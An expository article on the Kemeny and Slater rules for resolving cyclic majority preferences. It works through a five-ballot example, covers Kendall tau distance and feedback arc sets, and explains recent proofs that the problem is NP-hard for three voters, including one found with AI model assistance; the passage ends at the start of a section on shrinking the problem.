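# The Kemeny and Slater rules for repairing cyclic majorities, and what to do when several rankings tie as closest

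## Majority preferences that form a cycle

In social choice theory, the Kemeny and Slater rules are methods for combining many people's rankings of the same items into one ranking. They address a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If a group compares items two at a time and lets the majority settle each comparison, the results can form a cycle: most people prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so both rules choose the ranking closest to the votes. Under the Slater rule, this is the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities. Under the Kemeny rule, it is the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences of individual voters. Several rankings can tie as closest, and then neither rule alone gives a single answer.

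### From ballots to majorities

*Voters* rank a set of items called *alternatives*. Each voter submits a *ballot*, a ranking of all the alternatives from first to last without ties. The string abc stands for the ballot with a first, b second and c third. A ballot gives a preference between every pair of alternatives, so abc places a above b, a above c and b above c. With m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so four alternatives have six pairs and ten have 45.

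Between two alternatives, the majority prefers the one that more ballots rank higher. The *margin* is the number of ballots on the larger side minus the number on the smaller, so a 4 to 1 split has a margin of 3.

Three voters are enough to produce a *majority cycle*. If their ballots are abc, bca and cab, the first and third voters put a above b, the first and second put b above c, and the second and third put c above a. These 2-to-1 majorities form a cycle, even though no voter's own ranking contains one. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this the paradox of voting in 1951, and the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud named it the Condorcet effect in 1952, as Monjardet recounts in *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics*.

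Cycles are easier to see in a diagram with a point for each alternative and, for each pair, an arrow from the majority's choice to the other alternative. If the number of voters is odd, no pair can tie, so every pair gets exactly one arrow and the diagram is called a *majority tournament*. An alternative with arrows to all the others is a *Condorcet winner*. The three-voter example has none, since each alternative wins once and loses once.

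A tournament without cycles is the same thing as a ranking. If a tournament has no cycle, some alternative is unbeaten. Otherwise one could keep moving from each alternative to one that beats it, and with finitely many alternatives this would eventually lead back to one already visited, forming a cycle. Placing the unbeaten alternative first, removing it, and repeating with the rest produces a ranking that agrees with every arrow. Conversely, drawing an arrow from each alternative in a ranking to everything below it gives a tournament, which has no cycle because every arrow points down the ranking. Finding the cycle-free tournament closest to the majority's therefore means finding the closest ranking.

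A tournament that contains any cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to tell whether it has one. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members and begins x, y, z. If the arrow between x and z runs from z to x, then x, y and z form a cycle of three. If it runs from x to z, skipping y gives a shorter cycle. Either case contradicts the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest.

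### Five ballots on four alternatives

Five voters rank four alternatives, a to d, and submit the ballots abcd, bcda, bdac, cdab and dacb. These ballots are the running example in what follows.

| Pair | Ballots for the first | Ballots for the second | Majority | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | abcd, cdab, dacb | bcda, bdac | a over b, 3 to 2 | 1 |
| a, c | abcd, bdac, dacb | bcda, cdab | a over c, 3 to 2 | 1 |
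| a, d | abcd | bcda, bdac, cdab, dacb | d over a, 4 to 1 | 3 |
| b, c | abcd, bcda, bdac | cdab, dacb | b over c, 3 to 2 | 1 |
| b, d | abcd, bcda, bdac | cdab, dacb | b over d, 3 to 2 | 1 |
| c, d | abcd, bcda, cdab | bdac, dacb | c over d, 3 to 2 | 1 |

Two of the four triples are cyclic. In one, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. In the other, a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. All four also form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. None of the four is a Condorcet winner, and counting victories does not help much, since a and b have two each while c and d have one each.

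All three loops go through the arrow from d to a, because that is the only arrow into a. Reversing it would remove every cycle. But four of the five voters support this majority, while every other majority in the table is 3 to 2.

### Counting the distance between two rankings

The usual measure of how close two rankings are is the *Kendall tau distance*, which is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. The statistician Maurice Kendall introduced it in 1938. The rankings abc and bca disagree on the pair a, b and on the pair a, c but agree that b comes before c, so their distance is 2. Two of the five ballots, abcd and bdac, disagree on three of the six pairs (a and b, a and d, and c and d), so their distance is 3.

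The distance is 0 for identical rankings and reaches its maximum, m(m − 1)/2, when one ranking is the reverse of the other. It also equals the smallest number of swaps of adjacent alternatives that turn one ranking into the other. For example, bdac becomes abcd in three swaps, passing through badc and abdc. Monjardet draws this as a map with a point for every ranking and a line between any two that differ by one swap, so the distance between two rankings is the length of the shortest route between them. Going through a third ranking is therefore never shorter than going directly, a property any distance should have.

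The same count works between a ranking and a tournament with cycles. One lists the alternatives in the order of the ranking and counts the arrows that point from a lower alternative to a higher one.

### Any pattern of majorities can occur

Majority preferences can form any pattern, not just the cycle in the three-voter example. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for every pattern of pairwise preferences, there is a group of voters, each with a consistent ranking, whose majority preferences match it.

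The proof in Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein's *Tournament Solutions* uses two voters for each arrow. Suppose a must beat b, and the other alternatives are x, y and z. One voter submits abxyz and the other zyxab. Both rank a above b, which adds 2 to the margin of a over b. They rank every other pair in opposite orders, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Adding two such voters for each arrow produces the desired tournament, with at most m(m − 1) voters and a margin of 2 on every pair.

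The construction uses twelve voters to produce the arrows in the table above, but the three ballots abcd, bcda and dabc produce the same arrows. Brandt and colleagues report later work by Stearns and by Erdős and Moser showing that the number of voters needed to produce every tournament on m alternatives grows only in proportion to m/log m. Because this number keeps growing with m, no fixed number of voters can produce every tournament.

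McGarvey's theorem concerns the direction of the arrows, and Debord (1987) extended it to their sizes in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*. For any choice of margins on the pairs, some set of ballots produces exactly those margins, provided they are all even or all odd. This condition is necessary because, if n voters split on a pair and k of them are on the losing side, the margin is n − 2k, which is even exactly when n is even.

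McGarvey's pairs of voters also show why the condition is sufficient. Each pair of ballots changes one margin by 2 and leaves the rest alone, so enough of them will produce any set of even margins. Odd margins can be built by starting with any single ballot, which gives every pair of alternatives a margin of 1, and then correcting each margin in steps of 2. For the margins in the table, we can start with abcd, which already gets five of the six right. The remaining margin has a ahead of d by 1, but d should be ahead by 3. Adding two copies of the ballot pair dabc and cbda shifts this margin by the required 4, for a total of five ballots: abcd, dabc twice and cbda twice.

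These ballots differ from those in the example. One electorate has five people with five different rankings, while the other has two camps with nearly opposite rankings and one voter outside both. Yet all six pair counts are identical, so any rule that uses only pair counts, as the Slater and Kemeny rules do, must treat the two electorates the same way.

The majorities in a cycle can't all be unanimous, because no single ballot can agree with every one of them. In a cycle of three, a ballot can agree with at most two of the majorities, so at least one majority has the support of no more than two-thirds of the voters. In a cycle of four, the limit is three-quarters.

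Cycles seem to be rare in political elections. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, knows of two cases without a Condorcet winner among more than 300 American single-winner elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates. That count leaves out elections that have a Condorcet winner but a cycle among the lower candidates. Such a cycle doesn't matter when filling one office, but a complete ranking has to resolve it.

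### Where the idea of repair came from

Condorcet, who discovered these cycles, proposed in his *Essai* of 1785 to discard the majorities with the fewest votes, one after another, and adopt the opinion that the remaining ones express. This instruction is clear when three alternatives form a cycle and one majority is weaker than the other two. Discarding the weakest majority leaves two that determine the order.

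Majority preferences can also form a cycle with four alternatives. Monjardet gives an example with seven voters: three vote cbad, two badc and two adcb. The majorities are a over d by 7 to 0; b over a, b over d and c over b by 5 to 2; and a over c and d over c by 4 to 3. They contain the loop b, a, d, c and back to b. Dropping the two 4 to 3 majorities leaves only one ranking that agrees with the other four, cbad. Of all 24 possible rankings, cbad also has the most pairwise votes in its favour, with 28.

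On the five ballots above, the instruction does not determine a single ranking, because five of the six majorities are equally weak. Discarding all five leaves only "d above a", which half of all possible rankings satisfy. If they are instead discarded one at a time until no cycles remain, the result depends on which go first. Removing a over b and a over c gives bcda, while removing b over d and c over d gives dabc. Condorcet's wording does not specify which procedure to use, and scholars have long disagreed about what he meant for more than three alternatives.

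Guilbaud (1952) read Condorcet as wanting the consistent opinion that the largest number of votes supports. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, derived the same ranking from Condorcet's theory of probability, in which voters make mistakes about a correct order. Whether Condorcet intended this rule is a matter of interpretation, but the rule is definite and gives an answer, or a set of tied answers, for any number of alternatives.

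John Kemeny reached the same rule without starting from Condorcet's sentence. In *Mathematics without Numbers* (1959), he proposed that the group's ranking be the one with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. He allowed ties within rankings, whereas most later work assumes strict orders. Brunk and Hays published equivalent proposals in 1960, but few people noticed. Monjardet attributes the success of Kemeny's name to the popular textbook that Kemeny wrote with Laurie Snell in 1962.

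In 1961 Slater proposed repairing a set of pairwise preferences that contains cycles by finding the order that requires the fewest reversals. Mass et al. (1995) note that this smallest number is called Slater's i and that the orders that attain it, of which there can be several, are called "nearest adjoining orders". Slater's rule is closely related to Kemeny's, but it considers only which side won each pair and ignores by how much (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016, *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*).

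## Two distances from the votes to a ranking: the Slater and Kemeny rules

The Slater rule chooses a ranking closest to the majorities, while the Kemeny rule chooses a ranking closest to the ballots. These rankings can differ, and on the five ballots the two rules produce different winners. The difference is easiest to see with each ballot written as a list of digits.

### Ballots as lists of 0s and 1s

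A ballot ranking a, b, c and d can be written as six digits, one for each of the pairs ab, ac, ad, bc, bd and cd, in that order. A digit is 1 if the ballot places the first alternative in the pair above the second, and 0 if it places it below. The ballot bdac becomes 010110 because it places a above c, b above c and b above d, and reverses the other three pairs.

| Ballot | ab | ac | ad | bc | bd | cd |
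|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bcda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bdac | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cdab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dacb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of 1s | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *Hamming distance* between two lists is the number of positions where they differ. Here each position stands for a pair of candidates, so the Hamming distance between two rankings equals their Kendall tau distance.

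Six binary digits can form 64 lists, but four alternatives have only 24 rankings. The other 40 lists contain cycles. For instance, a list with 1 for ab, 1 for bc and 0 for ac puts a above b, b above c and c above a. The majority list, 110111, is one of these 40.

If cycles are allowed, the majority list has the smallest total distance to the ballots. The total is a sum over the six columns, so each column can be minimized separately. In the ab column, 1 disagrees with two ballots and 0 disagrees with three. Taking the majority's digit in every column gives 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 disagreements, and no list can have fewer. With an even number of voters, a column may split equally. Either digit then gives the same number of disagreements, so several lists can share the minimum.

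Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021), in *Is the preference of the majority representative?*, trace this fact to work by Barbut in 1980. They compare the majority to the median of a set of numbers, which has the smallest total distance to those numbers. They also show that the majority is still closest if each pair has its own positive weight and the distance is the sum of the weights of the disputed pairs. Only distances of this additive kind always make the majority closest. Spearman's distance, which compares the positions that two rankings give each alternative, is not one of them.

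### Two ways to rule out cycles

The list closest to the ballots may therefore not be a ranking, and there are two ways to find a replacement:

- The *Slater rule* takes the cycle-free list closest to the majority list.
- The *Kemeny rule* takes the cycle-free list with the smallest total distance to all the ballots.

For the five ballots, the Slater rule starts from 110111. This list contains cycles, so no ranking is at distance 0. The arrow from d to a is the only one that all the cycles share, so changing the third digit is the only single change that removes them. The result is 111111, the ranking abcd, which is the only Slater ranking and is at distance 1.

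The Kemeny rule uses the distance from each possible ranking to each ballot. The table gives these distances for abcd and for the three rankings with the smallest total distance.

| Ranking | to abcd | to bcda | to bdac | to cdab | to dacb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| dabc | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| bdac | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| bcda | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

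The Kemeny rule thus returns three tied rankings, and choosing among them requires a further method. Alternative a wins under the Slater rule but is first in none of the three, and it is last in bcda. Even these closest rankings do not fit the ballots well, since each contradicts 13 of the 30 pairwise preferences the five voters expressed.

### The cost of a ranking, pair by pair

The last column sums the distances ballot by ballot. Summing them pair by pair instead gives a formula that shows why abcd loses.

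Suppose p voters prefer x to y and q voters prefer y to x, with p larger than q. A ranking that places x above y contradicts q voters on this pair. A ranking that places y above x contradicts p voters, which is q plus the margin p − q. Every ranking therefore contradicts at least q voters here, and it contradicts a further p − q if it reverses the majority's arrow. Summing over all pairs gives:

total Kendall tau distance to the ballots = sum of the minority counts + sum of the margins of the reversed arrows

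*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) and *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) both start from this identity. Its first sum is the same for every ranking, so the Kemeny rule minimises the second.

In the example, the minority counts add up to 11, which is the total distance from the majority list to the ballots. The ranking abcd reverses the arrow from d to a, which has a margin of 3, so its total distance is 11 + 3 = 14. Each of the three tied rankings reverses two arrows, each with a margin of 1, so its total distance is 11 + 2 = 13.

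The identity also proves that no other ranking costs 13 or less. Reversing the arrow from d to a already brings the cost to 14. A ranking that keeps this arrow must break the cycle a, b, d by reversing either a over b or b over d, and must break the cycle a, c, d by reversing either a over c or c over d. That takes at least two reversals, and there are four ways to make exactly two:

| Reversed majorities | Result |
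|---|---|
| a over b, a over c | bcda |
| a over b, c over d | bdac |
| b over d, c over d | dabc |
| b over d, a over c | no ranking: a beats b, b beats c, c beats a |

This result depends on counting every pair equally, but the majority list does not. Suppose a disagreement about a and d counted half as much as any other. The majority list would stay the same, because it settles each pair separately. But reversing the arrow from d to a would add only 1.5 to the distance, while the other repairs would each add 2, so abcd would be the only closest ranking. Anyone who uses the Kemeny rule accepts that all pairs matter equally.

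Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, gives a geometric version of the same comparison. With three alternatives there are three pairs, so each list of digits is a corner of an ordinary cube. Six corners are rankings and the other two are the possible cycles. With more alternatives the cube has more dimensions, but the construction is the same. The corner nearest in straight-line distance to the average of the ballots' corners is the majority list, and the nearest corner that is a ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

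For the five ballots, the average is (0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), and its squared distance to the majority corner is 0.84. Each arrow a ranking reverses adds its margin divided by the number of voters, so the squared distance from the average is 0.84 + 3/5 = 1.44 for abcd and 0.84 + 2/5 = 1.24 for each of the three tied rankings. The Slater rule instead rounds the average to the majority corner first, then picks the ranking nearest to that corner. Rounding turns both 0.6 and 0.8 into 1, which discards the margins.

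### Reversing arrows and removing them

In graph theory, a *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves a diagram with no cycles. The minimum feedback arc set problem is to find the smallest such set or, if the arrows have weights, the one with the smallest total weight. The Slater rule solves the unweighted problem on the majority tournament, and the Kemeny rule solves the weighted problem, with the margins as weights.

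Both rules reverse arrows, however, while the definition of a feedback arc set removes them. Madarasi shows why the minimum is the same either way. In one direction, if we remove the arrows that any given ranking reverses, the remaining arrows all point down the ranking, so the removed ones are a feedback arc set.

Conversely, suppose that removing some set of arrows leaves no cycle. Then some ranking agrees with all the remaining arrows, so every arrow it reverses is in the removed set. The reversed arrows are themselves a feedback arc set. If the removed set is a smallest feedback arc set, it therefore contains only the reversed arrows, and reversing it instead of removing it produces the ranking. The same reasoning holds for the smallest total margin, since every arrow has a positive margin.

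The set does have to be minimal, meaning that every arrow in it is needed to break the cycles. Lampis (2022), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, states that reversing any feedback arc set of a tournament removes all cycles, which is too strong. All six arrows in the example form a feedback arc set, since removing them leaves no arrows and so no cycles, but reversing them all keeps every cycle, running the other way.

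In a tournament, each minimum feedback arc set corresponds to exactly one closest ranking, because the directions of all the arrows determine the order. So the three tied Kemeny rankings correspond to three different feedback arc sets of weight 2. If the number of voters is even, a pair can tie and have no arrow, and one set may then correspond to several rankings.

A feedback arc set problem with whole-number weights can also be turned into a Kemeny problem. Doubling the weights makes them all even without changing which set is smallest, and by Debord's theorem some group of voters then has exactly those margins. Peters explains how this makes Kemeny's problem at least as hard to compute as the feedback arc set problem. Operations researchers study both rules as the linear ordering problem, which *An updated survey on the linear ordering problem* (2010) defines as finding the linear order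 closest to a tournament, with or without weights.

### When the two rules agree

If the majorities form no cycle, both rules return the ranking that agrees with all of them. They also agree whenever all the margins are equal. Suppose there are n voters, m alternatives and a margin of w on every pair. Each pair has a minority of (n − w)/2, so the identity becomes:

total distance = (n − w)/2 × m(m − 1)/2 + w × number of reversed arrows

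Only the number of reversed arrows depends on the ranking, so the Kemeny rankings are exactly the Slater rankings. In the three-voter cycle abc, bca, cab, every margin is 1, and the formula gives a total distance of 3 plus the number of reversed arrows. Reversing any one arrow removes the cycle, so both rules return abc, bca and cab, each at a total distance of 4 from the votes.

The running example is one swap away from this case. If the voter who submitted dacb had submitted adcb instead, every majority would be 3 to 2. The ranking abcd would then be at Kemeny distance 12 + 1 = 13 from the votes, every other ranking would be at distance 14 or more, and both rules would return only abcd.

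The two rules always agree when the margins are equal, but they can also agree when the margins differ. The three ballots abcd, bcda and dabc, which share the running example's arrows, have a margin of 3 for b over c and 1 on every other pair. The Kemeny distance from these ballots is 6 for abcd and at least 7 for every other ranking, so the Kemeny rule chooses abcd, as the Slater rule does.

The simplest case of equal margins is a single voter whose pairwise choices contain a cycle, and Slater devised his method for this case. *Are we done with preference rankings?* (Nurmi 2014) describes the original setting, in which psychologists showed a subject objects two at a time to learn whether the choices came from one underlying order. Slater counted the choices that did not fit the nearest order. With one subject, the choices are also the majority results and every margin is equal, so the Slater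 and Kemeny rules are the same.

Later writers on voting added a majority vote before Slater's count. Nurmi argues that this step is not part of Slater's method and proposes instead adding up a ranking's distances from each person's own comparisons. This is Kemeny's calculation, extended to people whose comparisons may contain cycles.

### What the margins add

Nurmi illustrates the difference with eleven people and three alternatives. They prefer x to y by 9 to 2, y to z by 9 to 2, and z to x by 6 to 5. The majority version of Slater's rule returns a three-way tie, because reversing any of the three arrows removes the cycle. Adding up the individual distances gives xyz a total of 10, and no other ranking less than 16, because xyz reverses only the 6 to 5 majority. (These people cannot all have consistent rankings, since eleven rankings could supply at most 22 votes for a cycle of three majorities,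 and the example has 24.)

With four or more alternatives, the Slater winner can come last in the only Kemeny ranking. Klamler (2003), in *Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule*, constructs an electorate of nine voters whose majorities have the same directions as in the running example. Three vote abcd, two cbda, two dabc, one bcda and one dcba. The majorities for a over b and a over c are 5 to 4, and the other four are 6 to 3. The Slater ranking is again abcd, which reverses only the majority for d over a, with a margin of 3. The Kemeny rule instead reverses the two 5 to 4 majorities, whose margins total 2, and returns only bcda.

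Klamler generalises the example by placing m alternatives in a row, with every arrow pointing down the row except one, which runs from the last alternative to the first. Reversing that single arrow removes all cycles, so the row itself is the only Slater ranking whatever the margins are. The Kemeny ranking depends on three numbers:

- h, the margin of the last alternative over the first;
- l, the margin of the first over each alternative in the middle;
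- q, the margin on every other pair.

Reversing the one upward arrow adds h to the Kemeny distance. Moving the first alternative to the bottom instead adds l(m − 2), and moving the last to the top adds q(m − 2). If l is smaller than q and l(m − 2) is smaller than h, the Slater winner is last in the only Kemeny ranking. If q is smaller than l and q(m − 2) is smaller than h, the Slater ranking's last alternative is first in the only Kemeny ranking. The five ballots fall between these two cases, with l = q = 1, h = 3 and m = 4, so their tied set includes both bcda, with a at the bottom, and dabc, with d at the top.

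The Slater rule can override a very large majority. Suppose 50 voters submit dabc, 50 submit bcda and one submits abcd. The single voter decides four of the six pairs by 51 to 50, so the arrows are the same as in the running example. The Slater ranking is therefore abcd, which only one voter submitted, and it places a above d although the other 100 voters prefer d to a. Its total distance to the ballots is 300, while the same three Kemeny rankings as before, dabc, bdac and bcda, tie at 203.

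If every voter prefers x to y, every closest ranking under either rule places x above y. Suppose a ranking places y above x. Swapping the two produces a closer ranking. For any alternative z between them, everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, and everyone who prefers z to x also prefers z to y. The new ranking therefore agrees with at least as many majorities and votes on the pairs that involve z, and with more on the pair x, y.

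The Slater rule is also sensitive to bare majorities because it ignores margins. If the first of the five voters had submitted abdc instead of abcd, the majority between c and d would have reversed. The Slater rule would then return a tie between abdc, bdac and dabc instead of abcd alone. The Kemeny rule would return bdac and dabc, both of which were already in its tied set.

The Slater rule needs much less information than the Kemeny rule, only the winner of each pair. It can therefore be used when the votes haven't been counted or when there were no votes, as in a league where each team plays every other once. A change in the votes can affect its result only if it changes the winner of a pair. Ignoring the margins also helps when some pairs had far more voters than others, because a large margin may then reflect the number of voters more than how strongly they agreed. These advantages mostly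 disappear with complete ranked ballots, because the counts are already available and every voter has compared every pair. Discarding the margins then only hides how many voters a ranking contradicts.

### Other outputs and other questions

The same two distances also apply when the result need not be a full ranking. Lang, Monnot and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Electing and Ranking*, look for the closest diagram in which one alternative beats all the others and nothing is settled among the rest. Measuring distance from the majorities selects the alternatives with the most pairwise victories, which is the Copeland rule. Counting votes instead selects the winners under the Borda rule, which awards points for each position on a ballot, here 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the running example, the Copeland rule gives a tie between a and b, with two victories each, and the Borda rule gives a tie between b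 and d, with 8 points each, so a again does well only when the margins are ignored.

Both rules also extend to questions that aren't about preferences. *Judgment aggregation* is the study of how to combine yes or no answers to logically linked questions. Pairwise preferences are a special case, linked because they must not form a cycle. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) includes the general form of both rules. The general Slater rule changes as few majority answers as possible, and the general Kemeny rule, called the *median rule*, keeps as many individual answers as possible.

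In one example, 17 people judge five statements: "p and r", "p and s", "q", "p and q", and an unrelated statement t. Six people accept all five, four accept everything except "q" and "p and q", and seven accept only "q". The majority accepts "p and r" by 10 to 7 and "q" by 13 to 4. Together these imply "p and q", but the majority rejects "p and q" by 11 to 6. Either accepting "p and q" or rejecting "q" would make the majority answers consistent, so the Slater rule returns a tie between these two repairs. Accepting "p and q" overrides a margin of 5, while rejecting "q" overrides a margin of 9, so the median rule chooses the first repair and accepts all five statements.

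## Finding the closest ranking: hardness and algorithms

With four alternatives, one can find the closest rankings by checking all 24. This soon becomes impractical, because ten alternatives have 3,628,800 rankings and twenty have more than two quintillion. A better method finds one best order for each set of alternatives, building larger sets from smaller ones. It can store just one order per set because the penalty for placing a whole set above all the other alternatives does not depend on the order within the set. But the number of sets also grows quickly, from about a million for twenty alternatives to about a trillion for forty.

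Finding a Kemeny or Slater ranking is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. An algorithm is fast in this sense if the number of steps grows no quicker than a fixed power of the input's size. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think that none exists.

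The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is a *reduction*, a procedure that translates every instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an instance of the new one. Here, the procedure must produce a set of ballots whose closest ranking reveals the answer to the original instance.

### How few voters make the problem hard

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, using the link with feedback arc sets. Their proof needs more voters as the diagram grows, so it left open whether the problem is easy with few voters.

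Finding a closest ranking is easy for two voters. Any ranking's distances to the two ballots add up to at least the distance between the ballots, and each ballot attains this minimum, so both are closest rankings. Dwork and colleagues, working on merging results from several web search engines, proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard for four voters and for every larger even number.

Even panels are easier to handle in such proofs because they can tie on a pair, leaving it without an arrow. Bachmeier and colleagues later gave a simple explanation of the four-voter result, as Peters recounts. Their construction starts with any diagram and puts a new point in the middle of each arrow, so that x → y becomes x → z → y. Every cycle doubles in length, and cutting either half of an arrow breaks the same cycles as cutting the original, so the smallest feedback arc set keeps its size. Four voters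 can produce every diagram of this kind.

A panel with an odd number of members always produces a tournament, so a reduction must give a direction to every pair, including pairs it does not need, without changing the answer. Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked in 1992 whether the feedback arc set problem stays NP-hard on tournaments. Ailon, Charikar and Newman gave a reduction that used random choices, and Alon removed the randomness in 2006. The same year, Conitzer gave an explicit reduction from the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible.

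In 2019 Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments. Adding two voters with exactly opposite ballots changes no margin, so hardness for seven voters carries over to every larger odd number. The cases of three and five voters stayed open until July 2026, when Peters and Madarasi independently proved that the problem is NP-hard for three voters. Adding two opposite ballots extends this result to five voters.

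### Tournaments that a small panel cannot produce

By McGarvey's theorem, every tournament can be produced by some group of voters, but a panel of fixed size can produce only some of them. With 19 alternatives, three voters can't produce every tournament because there are more tournaments than ways to fill in three ballots. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, report earlier work showing that three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven alternatives but not every tournament on even eight.

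The size of the majorities, rather than counting, explains why three voters cannot produce every tournament on eight alternatives. With three voters, every majority has at least two-thirds of the votes. But for 96 of these tournaments, no electorate of any size can give every arrow more than 13/20 of the votes, which is less than two-thirds.

The size of the smallest tournament that five voters cannot produce is still uncertain. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, place it between 13 and 22 alternatives. They checked that five voters can produce every tournament on 12 alternatives and found several on 22 that five voters cannot produce. They also showed, in 22 hours on a laptop, that five voters cannot produce a highly symmetric tournament on 23 alternatives, a case Bachmeier and colleagues had left undecided after six weeks of computation.

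With three voters, every arrow in a three-alternative majority cycle has a margin of 1. Each ballot agrees with at most two of the cycle's three arrows, so the three ballots supply at most six votes. Each arrow needs at least two, so each gets exactly two. A reduction therefore cannot use large margins in these cycles to make some reversals count more than others.

Three voters cannot produce some of the tournaments in Conitzer's construction, even for a formula with only four clauses, so Peters designed a new tournament for three voters.

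### The reduction from maximum cut

The reduction starts from the *maximum cut* problem. Given some points and lines between them, the task is to divide the points into two groups, L and R, so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three lines can do so. The problem has been known to be NP-complete since 1976, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

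For each point, Peters creates six alternatives, A to F. Each beats all later letters, except that D beats A, E beats B, and F beats C. Three voters with the ballots AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF produce these 15 majorities, each by 2 to 1.

Any ranking of the six must reverse at least three arrows, because the cycles D → A → B → D, E → B → C → E and F → C → D → F have no arrow in common. Exactly two rankings reverse only three:

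- ABCDEF reverses D over A, E over B and F over C.
- DAEBFC reverses B over D, C over D and C over E.

A second set of cycles shows that no other ranking has only three reversals. The cycles D → A → C → D, E → B → D → E and F → C → E → F also have no arrow in common. A ranking with only three reversals must break all six cycles, so each reversed arrow must belong to one cycle from each set. Only six arrows do, and there are only two ways to choose three of them that break every cycle. The group A to F therefore works as a switch with two settings, each with three reversals. ABCDEF means that the point is in L, and DAEBFC means that it is in R.

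The settings must still hold when other alternatives enter the ranking. Margins cannot ensure this, so Peters replaces each of the six alternatives with a block of K copies, where K is far larger than the number of lines. Reversing an arrow between two blocks now means reversing K × K arrows between their copies, so no closest ranking reverses a fourth arrow between blocks. Peters also numbers the points and makes every alternative in an earlier group beat every alternative in a later one, which fixes the order of the groups.

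For each line between points i and j, the reduction adds two alternatives, ℓ and r. Both lose to all groups before i and beat all groups after j. Of the groups between i and j, they beat the first half and lose to the second half, so placing either one in group i or group j creates the same total disagreement with the other groups. There must be a group at the midpoint, so Peters spaces the numbers to ensure that one always exists.

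The distance they add then depends on the settings of the two switches. In group i, for example, ℓ loses only to A. If the group's order is ABCDEF, ℓ fits right after A and reverses nothing there. If it is DAEBFC, ℓ must stand either below D, which it beats, or above A, which beats it, and either position adds K. Similar arrows let ℓ stand in group j without reversing anything if point j is in L, and they reduce the distance r adds by K if at least one of the points is in R.

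| Point i | Point j | Extra cost of ℓ | Extra cost of r | Does the line cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 0 | K | no |
| L | R | 0 | 0 | yes |
| R | L | 0 | 0 | yes |
| R | R | K | 0 | no |

Each line that does not cross between the groups adds exactly K to the distance. Comparisons among the line alternatives also add to the distance, but K is larger than their total. The closest ranking therefore has as many crossing lines as possible, so a fast algorithm for finding it would also solve maximum cut quickly.

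Three ballots are enough to produce the whole tournament. Voters 1 and 3 list the groups in order, while voter 2 lists them in reverse. For each line, voter 1 puts ℓ and r inside group i, voter 2 puts them inside the middle group, and voter 3 puts them inside group j. In each of these groups, the other two voters disagree about whether ℓ and r come before or after the group's members, so the voter who puts them there decides the arrows. In group i, for instance, voter 1's order is AℓEFBrCD, so ℓ loses only to A.

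An AI model found the reduction. Peters had been asking language models for a five-voter proof for some time, with little success, until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced one after working alone for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. That proof used a switch with 26 alternatives. Peters simplified it with the same model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then asked GPT-5.6 to try three voters, and it found a reduction after about four more hours. Peters contributed the spacing of the numbers, which allowed a smaller switch and fewer cases, and wrote the paper. Peters also formalised the proof, with help from Claude models, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

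### The boundary between easy and hard cases

Madarasi's proof also reduces from maximum cut, but only for graphs in which every vertex has four edges. It uses twelve blocks per vertex, six of them as padding, and one alternative per edge. In both proofs the three voters split 2 to 1 on every pair of alternatives, so the Kemeny rankings are also the Slater rankings. Finding a Slater ranking is therefore also NP-hard for three voters.

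Madarasi's results also show how much agreement makes the problem easy. Suppose every majority among a fixed number of voters has at least a certain share of the votes. If this share is above two-thirds, there is no cycle, and the only closest ranking is the one that follows the majorities. If it is two-thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three up. With five voters, for example, the problem is easy when every majority is at least 4 to 1 and hard when 3 to 2 is allowed.

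Computing a proposed ranking's distance is fast. Checking that no other ranking is closer, or that the ranking is the only closest one, is hard even for three voters. Peters adds that three-voter hardness also holds for two related rules, one minimising the largest distance to any voter and the other minimising the sum of the squared distances.

### Shrinking the problem

Hardness proofs are about the worst case and use tournaments full of interlocking cycles. Real ballots usually agree much more, so an algorithm can settle most of the ranking before searching.

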